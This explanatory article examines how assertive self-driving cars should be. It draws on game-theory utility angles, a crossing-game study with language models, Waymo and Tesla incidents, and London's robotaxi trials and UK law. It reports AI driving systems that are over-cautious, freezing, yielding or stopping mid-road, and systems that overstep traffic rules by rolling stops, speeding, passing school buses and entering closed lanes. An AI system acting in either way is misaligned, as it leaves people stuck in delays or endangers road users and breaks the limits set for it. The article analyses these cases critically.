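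An angle φ of 0° puts all the weight on the car itself, 90° puts it all on other people, and 45° weights both equally.

Suppose a merge saves the car 4 seconds and costs another driver 2 seconds, and waiting is worth nothing to either of them. The utility of merging is:

- at 0°: 1 × 4 − 0 × 2 = 4
- at 45°: 0.71 × 4 − 0.71 × 2 = about 1.4
- at 70°: 0.34 × 4 − 0.94 × 2 = about −0.5

So the car merges at 0° and 45° but yields at 70°. It starts yielding at about 63°, where the tangent is 2, because the car gains twice as much from merging as the other driver loses.

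A considerate car won't always wait to merge. If merging would save 4 seconds for each of three cars stuck behind it, other people gain 12 seconds and lose 2. At 70° the utility is then about 10.8, so the car should merge. Google's 24 mph prototype was inconsiderate to the people behind it, though it may have looked polite.

The formula also doesn't account for collisions unless engineers include them in the rewards. A car set to 0° with no separate limit on risk would cut in front of the van whenever its software predicted that this would save time. The angle works best for choosing among actions that are already safe enough.

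Liu and colleagues applied the idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. When they switched their simulated car from saving its own energy to improving traffic flow, the average speed of downstream vehicles rose by at least 38%. The drivers were simulated, so the result depends on how well the model represents real ones.

In a July 2026 study, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another controlled a car crossing the pedestrian's path. The players could only speed up or slow down. Each started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed, and the first across won another 50. After a collision, the car's player got −100 and the pedestrian's player −150. The researchers recorded 3,456 games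 between pairs of humans, each lasting about six seconds.

In the successful games, it became clear early who would go first, and it was usually the player with the better starting position or speed. One player claimed priority while the other gave way, so their social value angles added up to about 90°. When the angles added up to less than 90°, both players were racing for the crossing, and when they added up to more, both were holding back.

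The researchers then asked five language models to take over from a player for two seconds at a time in recorded games. Given only a description of the task, three of the five took more collision risks than humans but were no more likely to get across first. When told to prioritize avoiding collisions, they became over-cautious and were less likely than humans to go first. Adding the three principles to the instructions gave the best balance between avoiding collisions and getting across first.

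Language models are too slow to play such a game live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each network played against 24 new people. When the network copied the version with the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic version, and 43% higher than when both players were human.

But it was only 12% higher than with the over-cautious version, so the over-cautious version also beat pairs of humans, by about 28%. This is partly because the scoring rewarded caution: the two players lost 250 points for a collision and earned 150 for a perfect crossing. The game also had no drivers queued behind the car, who would have suffered much of the delay from its caution on a real road.

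A network that imitated only the best human games did worse than one that imitated all of them. Yang and colleagues think this is because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Deleting speeders from a car's training data can leave a similar gap. When a network played against a copy of itself, it scored better if it took account of which player had the advantage. Similarly, two identical cars that yield equally readily will both wait unless they have some way to break the tie.

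The players pressed keys and nobody could get hurt. They also thought they were playing against other people, so the study can't show how they would treat a car they knew would stop for them.

### Will people take advantage of a cautious car?

If a car always gives way, people have a reason to make it do so. Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out in front of a car, values each second at 1 point, and counts being hit as a loss of 100,000. If p is the chance that the car fails to stop, stepping out is worth:

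10 − 100,000p

If a human driver would fail to stop once in 1,000 times, the expected payoff from crossing is −90, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car would fail once in 100,000 times, the payoff is +9, so the pedestrian steps out. A car that stops more reliably therefore gives people more reason to walk in front of it.

*For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) quotes Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a Google team that fixed problems from the test drives, as saying that if a car is always yielding, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day". Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked with the team, similarly told The Robot Report that drivers at four-way stops who don't assert their right to go will lose it to others, even those who arrived later.

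An experiment supports them. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 New York drivers behaved in a virtual-reality simulator when they met a self-driving car at a junction. One type of car always yielded, another never did, and a third decided with the help of a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The table counts the trials in which the human went first.

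| Type of car | Car had priority | Priority unclear | Human had priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 | 36 of 49 | 61 of 75 |
| Trained on human drivers | 34 of 75 | 30 of 50 | 52 of 75 |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 | 3 of 50 | 4 of 74 |

When the self-driving car had priority, people went first in 72% of trials with the car that always yielded and 45% with the car trained on human drivers. The car that never yielded went first almost every time, including when it should have given way. Priority had the most effect on who went first with the car trained on human drivers, which suggests that copying human drivers preserved more of the priority norm than either fixed rule did.

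Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a formula, called a response map, that predicts a driver's acceleration or braking from the positions of both cars over the previous three seconds. Where priority was unclear, drivers accelerated earlier when they met the yielding car and slowed down for the other two. An interaction-aware planner needs this kind of prediction. But people's responses depend on how the car has been driving, so a response map fitted to a cautious car won't be accurate after engineers make it drive more assertively.

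These results don't prove that people learn to exploit timid cars. A car that always yields will usually go second, even if the human only wants to get the encounter over with. To test for exploitation, researchers would need to see whether the same drivers become pushier after meeting the car many times. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Somebody deliberately blocked a Cruise car in North Beach, and Reid admits to having fun slowing down the Nissan, knowing that it wouldn't overtake. Liu and colleagues cite research showing how attackers could exploit a car's prosocial settings.

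Some of what looks like exploitation is also just people using their right of way. For instance, British pedestrians who step out more readily when a self-driving car is turning into a side road will be doing what the Highway Code intended.

A car can avoid losing its turn every time, without threatening anyone, by inching forward. This shows other drivers that it intends to go, while still being able to stop, and most who see it moving will wait. Other remedies are riskier. Johnson reports that Google's cars followed other vehicles on freeways more closely than some driving manuals recommend, to discourage people from cutting in. This leaves a car less room to stop if the vehicle in front brakes hard.

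## When have self-driving cars driven too aggressively, and why?

Self-driving cars have driven past stopped school buses, made an illegal U-turn in front of the police and entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Such aggressive driving has different causes. The developer may have chosen a bolder style or, with driver assistance, the user may have picked a faster setting. In other cases the car may have copied human drivers or misread the scene. It is often impossible to tell which without the company's records.

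### Waymo's change of style

For years, Waymo's taxis in San Francisco had a reputation for giving way to everybody. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in them, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. By late 2025 she thought they got around as well as a human Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars more closely than a person would.

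Waymo made its cars bolder on purpose. Ludwick, the Waymo manager who gave the example of the delivery truck, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He called the change "really necessary" for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, but he didn't explain how Waymo had done it.

How the cars then behaved on the street is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from people who happened to be nearby. Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was behind two Waymos in a tunnel in September 2025 when both changed lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. Marc Schreiber was still on a pedestrian crossing when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Neither account shows that a Waymo broke the law, and many human drivers would have done the same.

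Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop with several lanes. It set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later it changed lanes without signalling. The first move looks like the "piggybacking" that researchers have seen among human drivers at these junctions, so the car may have learned it from them. It is harder to see why Waymo would choose to omit the signal, since that saves no time. The car may have copied the many drivers who don't signal, but a fault is also plausible.

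The report with the least support is of a rolling stop. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed down at a junction without quite stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop. Both could be true, because a learned policy doesn't always do what its designers intended, but one second-hand story isn't enough to show that the car failed to stop.

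In the early hours of 27 September 2025, two police officers looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it. They pulled the car over but found no driver to ticket (Har, 2025, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*). The police department called the turn a "glitch", and Waymo said it was looking into the situation.

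Waymo doesn't seem to have published a cause. The camera may have missed the sign, the map may have lacked it, or the system may have recognised the sign and turned anyway. If the car missed the sign, making Waymo's cars less assertive wouldn't prevent the error, because a timid car would have made the same illegal turn, only more slowly. The U-turn would then not be an example of the cars' new style, although Bindley presents it as one.

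### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

Tesla's "full self-driving" software, or FSD, is driver assistance in the cars Tesla sells to the public. Tesla programmed an early version to make rolling stops. At junctions with a stop sign on every road, the car could go through at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to Tesla's recall report, it did this only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a clear enough view and detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update.

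Many American drivers roll through stop signs, so Tesla's rolling-stop feature made its cars drive more like people. Tesla's engineers chose a threshold and a list of conditions for the behaviour instead of having the cars learn it from recordings, so Tesla could remove it by changing a setting.

In October 2025, Tesla released a selectable speed profile called "Mad Max". Some users said on social media that it exceeded speed limits. Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* that Tesla shared a post recommending the mode to people who are running late and describing how the car would weave through traffic. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying the law.

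The driver picks the profile, but Tesla decides how fast it will go and how small a gap it will take. Driving at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone saves the driver 20 seconds a mile, but it increases the braking distance by 44%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The people most exposed to the risk, such as pedestrians, have no say in the choice and don't benefit from the time saved.

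Nobody has to supervise a car that runs on an automated driving system, so responsibility can't be divided this way. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 of these cars. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cause is still unknown. School-zone limits usually apply only at certain times, so a car could break one by relying on the normal limit in its map, by missing a flashing light, or by copying drivers who ignore the school-zone limit.

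### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation into FSD (PE25012) in October 2025. NHTSA (2025) estimated that about 2.9 million Teslas had the software and started with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main types of violation, and complaints that described more than one type appear in more than one row.

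| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or not stopping or detecting it properly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for going straight on | 6 | 4 | 1 |

We can't work out from these numbers how often FSD breaks the law. Fifty-eight reports from 2.9 million cars is one report for every 50,000 cars, but some owners rarely use the software, and most people whose car briefly crosses a line won't write to a regulator. To calculate a useful rate, we would need the number of miles driven with FSD on, which NHTSA later asked Tesla to provide.

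In at least some of the six red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. An impatient driver would be more likely to speed through as the light changed. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem. This suggests that the system misread something about that junction, such as which light applied to which lane.

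Copying human drivers could also have contributed. American drivers can usually turn right at a red light after stopping, so recordings of their driving contain many cars that stop at a red light and then go. A policy that learned this pattern, but not that it applies only to right turns, would make the same mistake. The public reports don't show whether this happened.

Because FSD is a driver-assistance system, NHTSA is also investigating whether drivers had enough warning to prevent a violation. If two cars are approaching each other at 40 mph and one starts to move into the other's lane, they close by about 54 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might need to notice and react. The driver has more time at a red light, because a car that sets off at 2 m/s² moves only about 2.3 metres in 1.5 seconds. But a driver may look away because the car has stopped safely, and if it sets off at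 that moment, it will be nine metres into the junction after three seconds.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports by December 2025. The agency asked Tesla to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the software detected, what it planned, what it showed the driver and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. These details could show whether the software misread a traffic light or read it correctly and chose to run it.

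Tesla's first deadline to answer was 19 January 2026. In March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave it until 13 April to hand over its tests and a list of its software changes. Also in March, according to the news site Electrek, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, while PE25012 continued. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a result in PE25012 since then.

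### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm (a folding sign on its side) is extended, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA started looking into reports of Waymo cars failing to stop. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented another six. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

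Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, after updating their software in November, but the school-bus violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars, and said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The update therefore didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell from this whether violations became more or less frequent, because the cars had almost a year after the update in which to meet more buses. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

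According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". A car that hadn't detected the bus would have had no reason to slow down for it, so the mistake may lie in how the system determined that it could go again. At a stop sign or behind a double-parked truck, a driver can stop and then go when the road is clear. At a school bus, the driver has to wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds away, even if the road looks clear.

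Waymo was teaching its cars to go around stopped delivery trucks at about the time of these violations. A stopped truck with its hazard lights on looks a lot like a school bus with its red lights flashing, so a policy trained to pass one may also pass the other. Waymo hasn't said that this caused the violations, and the defect may be unrelated. But this is a known risk of training, so engineers who change a policy's behaviour in one situation need to test similar situations, especially those where the correct behaviour is the opposite.

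### Closed lanes and police directions

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, in 2026, after Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway on-ramps. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company's recall papers list eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and the cars didn't hit anything.

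In one incident, three Waymos entered a construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In another, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a police traffic break, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, which gives crews ahead time to remove debris or clear a crash.

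California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The department was concerned about "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

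Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which together seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane recall, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

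The collision at the junction is the clearest case of a car misreading a scene, because Waymo has explained what changed just before it. For the closed-lane incidents, Waymo says only that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. The software could have failed to detect the cones, relied on a map that showed the lane as open, or detected the closure but found no way out of the lane.

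### Why temporary human instructions are hard to learn

Temporary instructions can require a car to do the opposite of what it has learned. A driver normally goes on green and waits on red, but has to do the reverse if an officer says so. Drivers usually have to get out of the way of a police car with flashing lights, but during a traffic break they have to stay behind it. Overtaking a slow vehicle normally makes sense when the road beside it is empty, so a planner that treats the police car as an ordinary slow vehicle may reasonably try to pass it, even though it has misunderstood the scene.

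Recordings of human drivers may not help much with traffic breaks, because most drivers in one are in the middle of the queue, following the car in front. A policy trained on their driving could learn to stay behind slow traffic without learning anything about the police car. This is causal confusion again, and the mistake would show only when the self-driving car was at the front of the queue.

These situations are also rare for any one car. The recall papers list 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, or about one every four days across the fleet. If all 4,488 cars had been in use throughout, each would have had one about every 45 years. The true rate on freeways is higher, because many of the cars spend little or no time there, but a test of a few hundred cars for a week could easily miss the problem.

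An instruction can also remain in force after the car loses sight of the person who gave it. Suppose an officer at a green light holds up a hand to stop the car, and a bus then blocks the car's view of the officer for three seconds. A policy that uses only the current image would detect the green light but no officer, so the car would go. To stay stopped, the system needs some memory of the instruction.

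One simple design gives the system a level of confidence that the instruction still applies. It starts at 100%, and the system multiplies it by a fixed number for every tenth of a second that the officer is out of sight. The car goes when its confidence falls below 50%:

confidence after n steps = kⁿ

If k is 0.95, the confidence after three seconds is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the car has already set off into the junction. If k is 0.999, the confidence is still 97%, but if the officer drives away, the car will wait another 69 seconds at a green light. Changing k therefore trades over-assertiveness for over-caution. A better system would use more of the scene, as people do without thinking, such as whether a bus is blocking the view or the cross traffic has stopped moving.

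The system also has to decide whom to obey. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. People could easily misuse a car that obeyed everyone, but if it obeyed only uniformed police, it would ignore a construction worker holding a stop sign. Written rules can specify who has authority, but they can't help the car recognise a man in a yellow jacket as a member of the road crew.

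Simulation can provide many more examples than real roads do. Engineers can put an officer at a junction, hide the officer behind a bus and penalise the car for moving. But they can simulate only the gestures and roadblocks they have thought of, and people improvise others. Hogan expects companies to deal with the remaining cases one recall at a time. This is acceptable if each mistake is minor, but a car that enters a closed lane could hit people who may be working there.

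### Should a car break a rule when people would?

The best argument for letting a car break a rule is that it sometimes can't drive sensibly otherwise. For example, it may have to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. And if a police officer orders a driver to go through a red light, staying put would be a violation.

People also break rules for convenience, and some want self-driving cars to do it too. Drossler makes rolling stops when she thinks it is safe, and she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk. Schreiber preferred Waymos when they followed the law strictly, and was surprised when one didn't wait for him to get clear.

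Tesla's rolling stop saves little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) to a full stop and then returns to that speed, braking and accelerating at 2 m/s², takes about 1.25 seconds longer than one that rolls through, plus any time it spends stationary. A fleet that made 100,000 rolling stops a day would save its passengers about 35 hours a day in total.

Tesla's feature worked only when the car detected nobody nearby, so it was dangerous mainly when the sensors had missed somebody. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect that person. Suppose the extra time would reveal a missed pedestrian in the car's path at one junction in a million. Without the stop, the same fleet would drive at somebody about every ten days. Any collisions would be slow, and most people would probably get out of the way, but saving 1.25 seconds is a poor reason to take the risk.

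A supporter of rolling stops could argue that human drivers also fail to notice pedestrians, probably more often than the car does, and that police rarely stop them for rolling through. It does seem unfair to hold the safer driver to a stricter standard, but the law doesn't permit people to roll through either, and a company that programs a rolling stop makes the exception for its whole fleet.

Teaching a car to break rules by example is also difficult because recordings of human drivers don't mark which violations were necessary. The recordings include drivers crossing a line to pass a truck, rolling through a stop sign and doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone. A policy that learns to bend one rule may learn to bend others too. Engineers can avoid some of this by writing the exceptions explicitly.

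A self-driving car should therefore be able to break a rule when obeying it would leave the car stuck or create a greater danger, or when somebody with authority tells it to. Saving a few seconds isn't a good enough reason. This standard would allow most of what Ludwick describes, since he defends going around a delivery truck but not running stop signs. It would rule out the rolling stop, even at 5.6 mph, and any speed profile that exceeds the limit because the passenger is late.

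## How are self-driving cars being prepared for British roads?

Waymo's cars learned to drive in American cities, and the company now wants to run driverless taxis in London. Much of what the cars have learned still applies. A cyclist looks about the same in both countries, and a pedestrian staring at a phone may step into the road in either. But British traffic keeps to the left, and many of the rules and driving norms are different.

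| Situation | Most American cities | London |
|---|---|---|
| Turning across oncoming traffic | Turn left | Turn right |
| Red light | Drivers may usually turn right after stopping | Drivers must wait for a green light or green arrow |
| Double yellow line | Separates opposing traffic | Runs along the kerb and bans parking |
| Small junction where no road has priority | Often a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first | Often a mini-roundabout, where drivers give way to the right |
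| Ambulance coming up behind | Pull over to the right and stop | Let it pass, but keep obeying signs and lights |

Engineers could adapt some American driving recordings for Britain by mirroring them. A left turn in Phoenix, when flipped, looks like a right turn in Britain, with the oncoming cars on the correct side. But flipping a recording of a driver turning right on red shows the driver turning left on red, which is illegal in Britain. Mirroring also reverses the writing on signs. American recordings don't include British zebra crossings, which have flashing amber globes.

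Familiar road markings can also mislead a car when they have a different meaning in Britain. A driving policy trained where double yellow lines separate opposing traffic could mistake the ones along a London kerb for the middle of the road.

Narrow streets are harder because drivers rely on norms to get through them. Many London side streets carry two-way traffic but have parked cars on both sides, which leaves room for only one moving car. The driver nearer to a gap in the parked cars usually pulls in and waits. If the narrow stretch is 100 metres long, a car at 15 mph takes about 15 seconds to get through, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 100 metres in that time. To be sure of not meeting anyone, a self-driving car would need to see 200 metres of clear road before setting off, so on a busy or winding street it might wait a very long time. If it set off without planning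 where to pull in, it could get stuck facing a van, like the simulated cars in Tartu that met while overtaking and froze.

Emergency vehicles' sirens and light patterns also vary between cities, and flashing and solid lights don't mean the same thing everywhere, according to Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, whom Koopman quotes in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* If a car can't determine whether somebody waving it through a red light has the authority, it can request help from a remote operator. A backlog of these requests built up during the San Francisco power cut, so a London service will need enough operators, and they will need to recognise British uniforms.

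### Waymo's four steps

On 14 April 2026, Waymo (2026) described how it had prepared its system for London. The company tested the system on a closed course, and local professionals drove the cars for tens of thousands of miles on London roads. Waymo used data from these drives to train the system in a simulated London. That month, the cars started driving themselves on public roads, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

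On a closed course, staff can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian walking out from behind a van, without endangering the public. The human-driven miles show how London streets look to the car's sensors and how people there behave. But tens of thousands of miles provide little data on rare events. If an ambulance forced its way through a narrow street once every 10,000 miles, Waymo would have about five examples from 50,000 miles of driving.

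In simulation, engineers can turn those five examples into thousands by changing the width of the street, the position of the ambulance and the behaviour of other drivers. The simulated drivers have to react as Londoners do, though, or the car may become too timid or too pushy. The recordings help, but they show how Londoners react to a human-driven car. People may treat a self-driving car differently, especially if it hesitates.

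Real Londoners therefore respond to the system's own decisions in only one of the four steps, automated driving with a specialist at the wheel. London City Hall says Waymo's test fleet has 100 vehicles, which don't carry passengers. Panigrahi told Koopman that a commercial service would begin with a few cars in an area smaller than Waymo's test area, then expand slowly.

Waymo also cites its record in the United States, where its cars had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by April. This is good evidence that the system can detect a cyclist and brake in time. It is much weaker evidence that the system can handle the situations in the table, because American roads have few mini-roundabouts and no British-style zebra crossings.

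### Wayve's supervised taxis

Wayve has tested cars with safety drivers in London for years, so its policy learned to drive on the left from the start. In February 2026, *Self-driving taxis hit London, a city with such complex streets* (Chan, 2026) described a ride through heavy traffic in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E avoided jaywalkers and cyclists and got through roadworks. One ride with a journalist can show that a car can do these things, but not how often it fails.

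Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. According to Wayve (2026), anyone who requests certain kinds of Uber may be matched with one of its cars at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. The cars will go anywhere in London except the airports. Wayve can offer such a large area immediately because each car has a safety driver, who can take over on any street the system can't handle.

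London's supervised robocab service is small. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 vehicles at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. The government had earlier promised driverless taxis by the spring.

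The safety driver is also a legal requirement. The cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, like any minicab, and these must have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In May 2026, the government opened a separate permit scheme for taxis without a driver, but Wayve and Uber didn't use it for this launch.

If each of the 12 cars drives 100 miles a day, they will cover about 440,000 miles in a year, which is enough to measure common faults. If the cars hesitated needlessly once every 50 miles, they would do so nearly 9,000 times. But a good safety driver may take over after a few seconds, and people on the pavement would then see a car that hardly hesitated. To judge the system, TfL would need to know how often the drivers intervened and what the car was doing each time.

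### What people have seen in London

Waymo's test cars in London have a person in the driver's seat even when the software is driving, so a bystander who sees one do something odd can't tell whether the person or the software was in control. Waymo says a human was driving in the two most serious incidents.

Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car hit a motorcycle on the Old Kent Road in south London. The car was pulling out of a queue to turn right into a side street, and the motorcyclist was coming the other way. Waymo told James O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that one of its specialists had been driving manually. It said the collision was at low speed and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance.

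O'Malley understands that the car had been driving itself along the road until it stopped in the traffic. The specialist then switched the software off, pulled out and hit the motorcycle. O'Malley sees the crash as another example of the danger of human drivers, and it isn't evidence that Waymo's software misjudges right turns. But a person who has been supervising a car may judge a gap less well just after taking over than someone who has been driving all along. It would also help to know why the specialist took over, because if the software was letting usable gaps go by, its over-caution may have contributed to the crash.

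In April, a Waymo car drove through police tape into a crime scene on Harlesden High Street in north-west London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. Elliott reports in *‘Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing* that Waymo again said a human was driving, and that the driver had been suspended. It added that the car would have identified the danger and stopped if it had been in automated mode.

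Elliott also reports two incidents that give reason to doubt this claim. A driverless Waymo ended up at a crime scene in Atlanta in February, and another took a passenger through a police standoff in Los Angeles in December 2025. Waymo may have improved its software since then, or the tape in Harlesden may have been easier to recognise. The company could test its claim by running the software on the sensor data from Harlesden and checking whether it would have braked.

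It is less clear who was driving the Waymo cars that kept entering Elder Street, a short dead end near Shoreditch, and having to reverse out. Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by ‘lost’ Waymo vehicles* reports that the noise had woken residents in the early hours for more than a month. According to NDTV, a metal barrier closes the street to through traffic, and local drivers know to avoid it.

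Panigrahi told Koopman that the cars were there to collect data, and that a real taxi service would rarely send so many cars down one small street. Waymo now has enough data from the area and avoids it. If Panigrahi is right, the cars weren't lost, and the mistake was in planning the tests. The cars still broke a norm that no traffic law covers. Reversing out of a dead end at 3 a.m. bothers nobody if a resident does it once a year, but it becomes a nuisance when a fleet does it every night, even if every car drives perfectly.

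In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (October 2026), the transport writer Christian Wolmar described cycling past a self-driving test car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane one-way street. Another car was parking, and he thought the test car couldn't determine whether it was in the way.

The software may well have been over-cautious, but Wolmar doesn't name the company, or say how long the car waited or whether it was in automated mode. A careful driver also waits while somebody reverses into a parking space, and the wait becomes over-cautious once the other car is in the space and the road is clear. Wolmar has also written a book arguing that driverless cars will fail, so he is more likely than most people to notice and remember an example of over-caution.

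The executive director of the Road Safety Foundation had the opposite experience. In The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026), she describes a 24-minute ride in a self-driving car that was "courteous and confident, not hesitant" and took gaps without dithering. The ride convinced her that the technology could work in London.

Hundreds of people cross the road outside Holborn Underground station all day, and Wolmar predicts that a cautiously driven car will never get through. This is an example of the freezing robot problem, and a car that can creep forward as human taxi drivers do should manage it. Wayve's taxis already serve the area, so the company could check the prediction and publish how often they pass the station without an intervention.

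### What the London Assembly heard

The London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the mayor, spent much of 2026 investigating self-driving taxis. In October, its Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it had heard about "vehicle hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk". The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, connected this evidence to concerns about congestion and road danger. The committee also heard about poor coordination with the emergency services.

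The committee paid particular attention to Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when self-driving taxis arrived there. He questioned the companies' safety claims and, according to Wolmar, told the committee that the taxis had increased congestion, largely because they were so cautious that they often stopped in the middle of the road.

Tumlin has seen more driverless taxis at work than almost any other transport official, and his agency collected hundreds of incident reports. But many of those reports were about Cruise, and his evidence about the taxis' arrival dates from before Waymo made its cars more assertive. London could therefore have fewer blocked streets than San Francisco did, but more close passes.

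The committee also wasn't convinced that American safety studies would apply to London's more complicated roads. O'Malley is less worried, since central San Francisco is also dense and full of pedestrians and cyclists. The studies may be a good guide to faults around crowds, which are common in both cities, but a poorer guide to faults on two-way streets with room for only one car, which are much more typical of London.

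The committee concluded that it hadn't heard enough evidence to welcome the taxis. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that the committee called for strict safety standards, data sharing, closer work with the emergency services and monitoring of how many miles the taxis drive empty. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed introducing the taxis and 29% supported it.

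Waymo responded that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". The trade body techUK, whose members include companies developing self-driving vehicles, had already told the committee that London could trust the technology, drawing on its members' experience of running it. Neither statement shows how often the cars hesitate on London streets. The companies have records that could show this, so the committee's demand for data is its most useful recommendation.

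### What the law requires

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. By this definition, Wayve's taxis and Waymo's test cars don't yet travel autonomously in London.

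Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An infraction is, broadly, anything that would be an offence if a human driver did it. The government has to judge safety and legality for the places and conditions in which the car will drive, so a car could pass for central London and fail for country lanes. Similarly, a good record in Phoenix doesn't prove that a car can drive safely in London.

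The best-known part of the standard comes from a separate document, the statement of safety principles. The government must write these principles with the aim that authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads will be safer with the cars than without them.

The principles aren't in force yet. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, is a consultation on a draft. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary, there are ten draft principles and the consultation closes on 9 September 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement of principles before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Wright reports that the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

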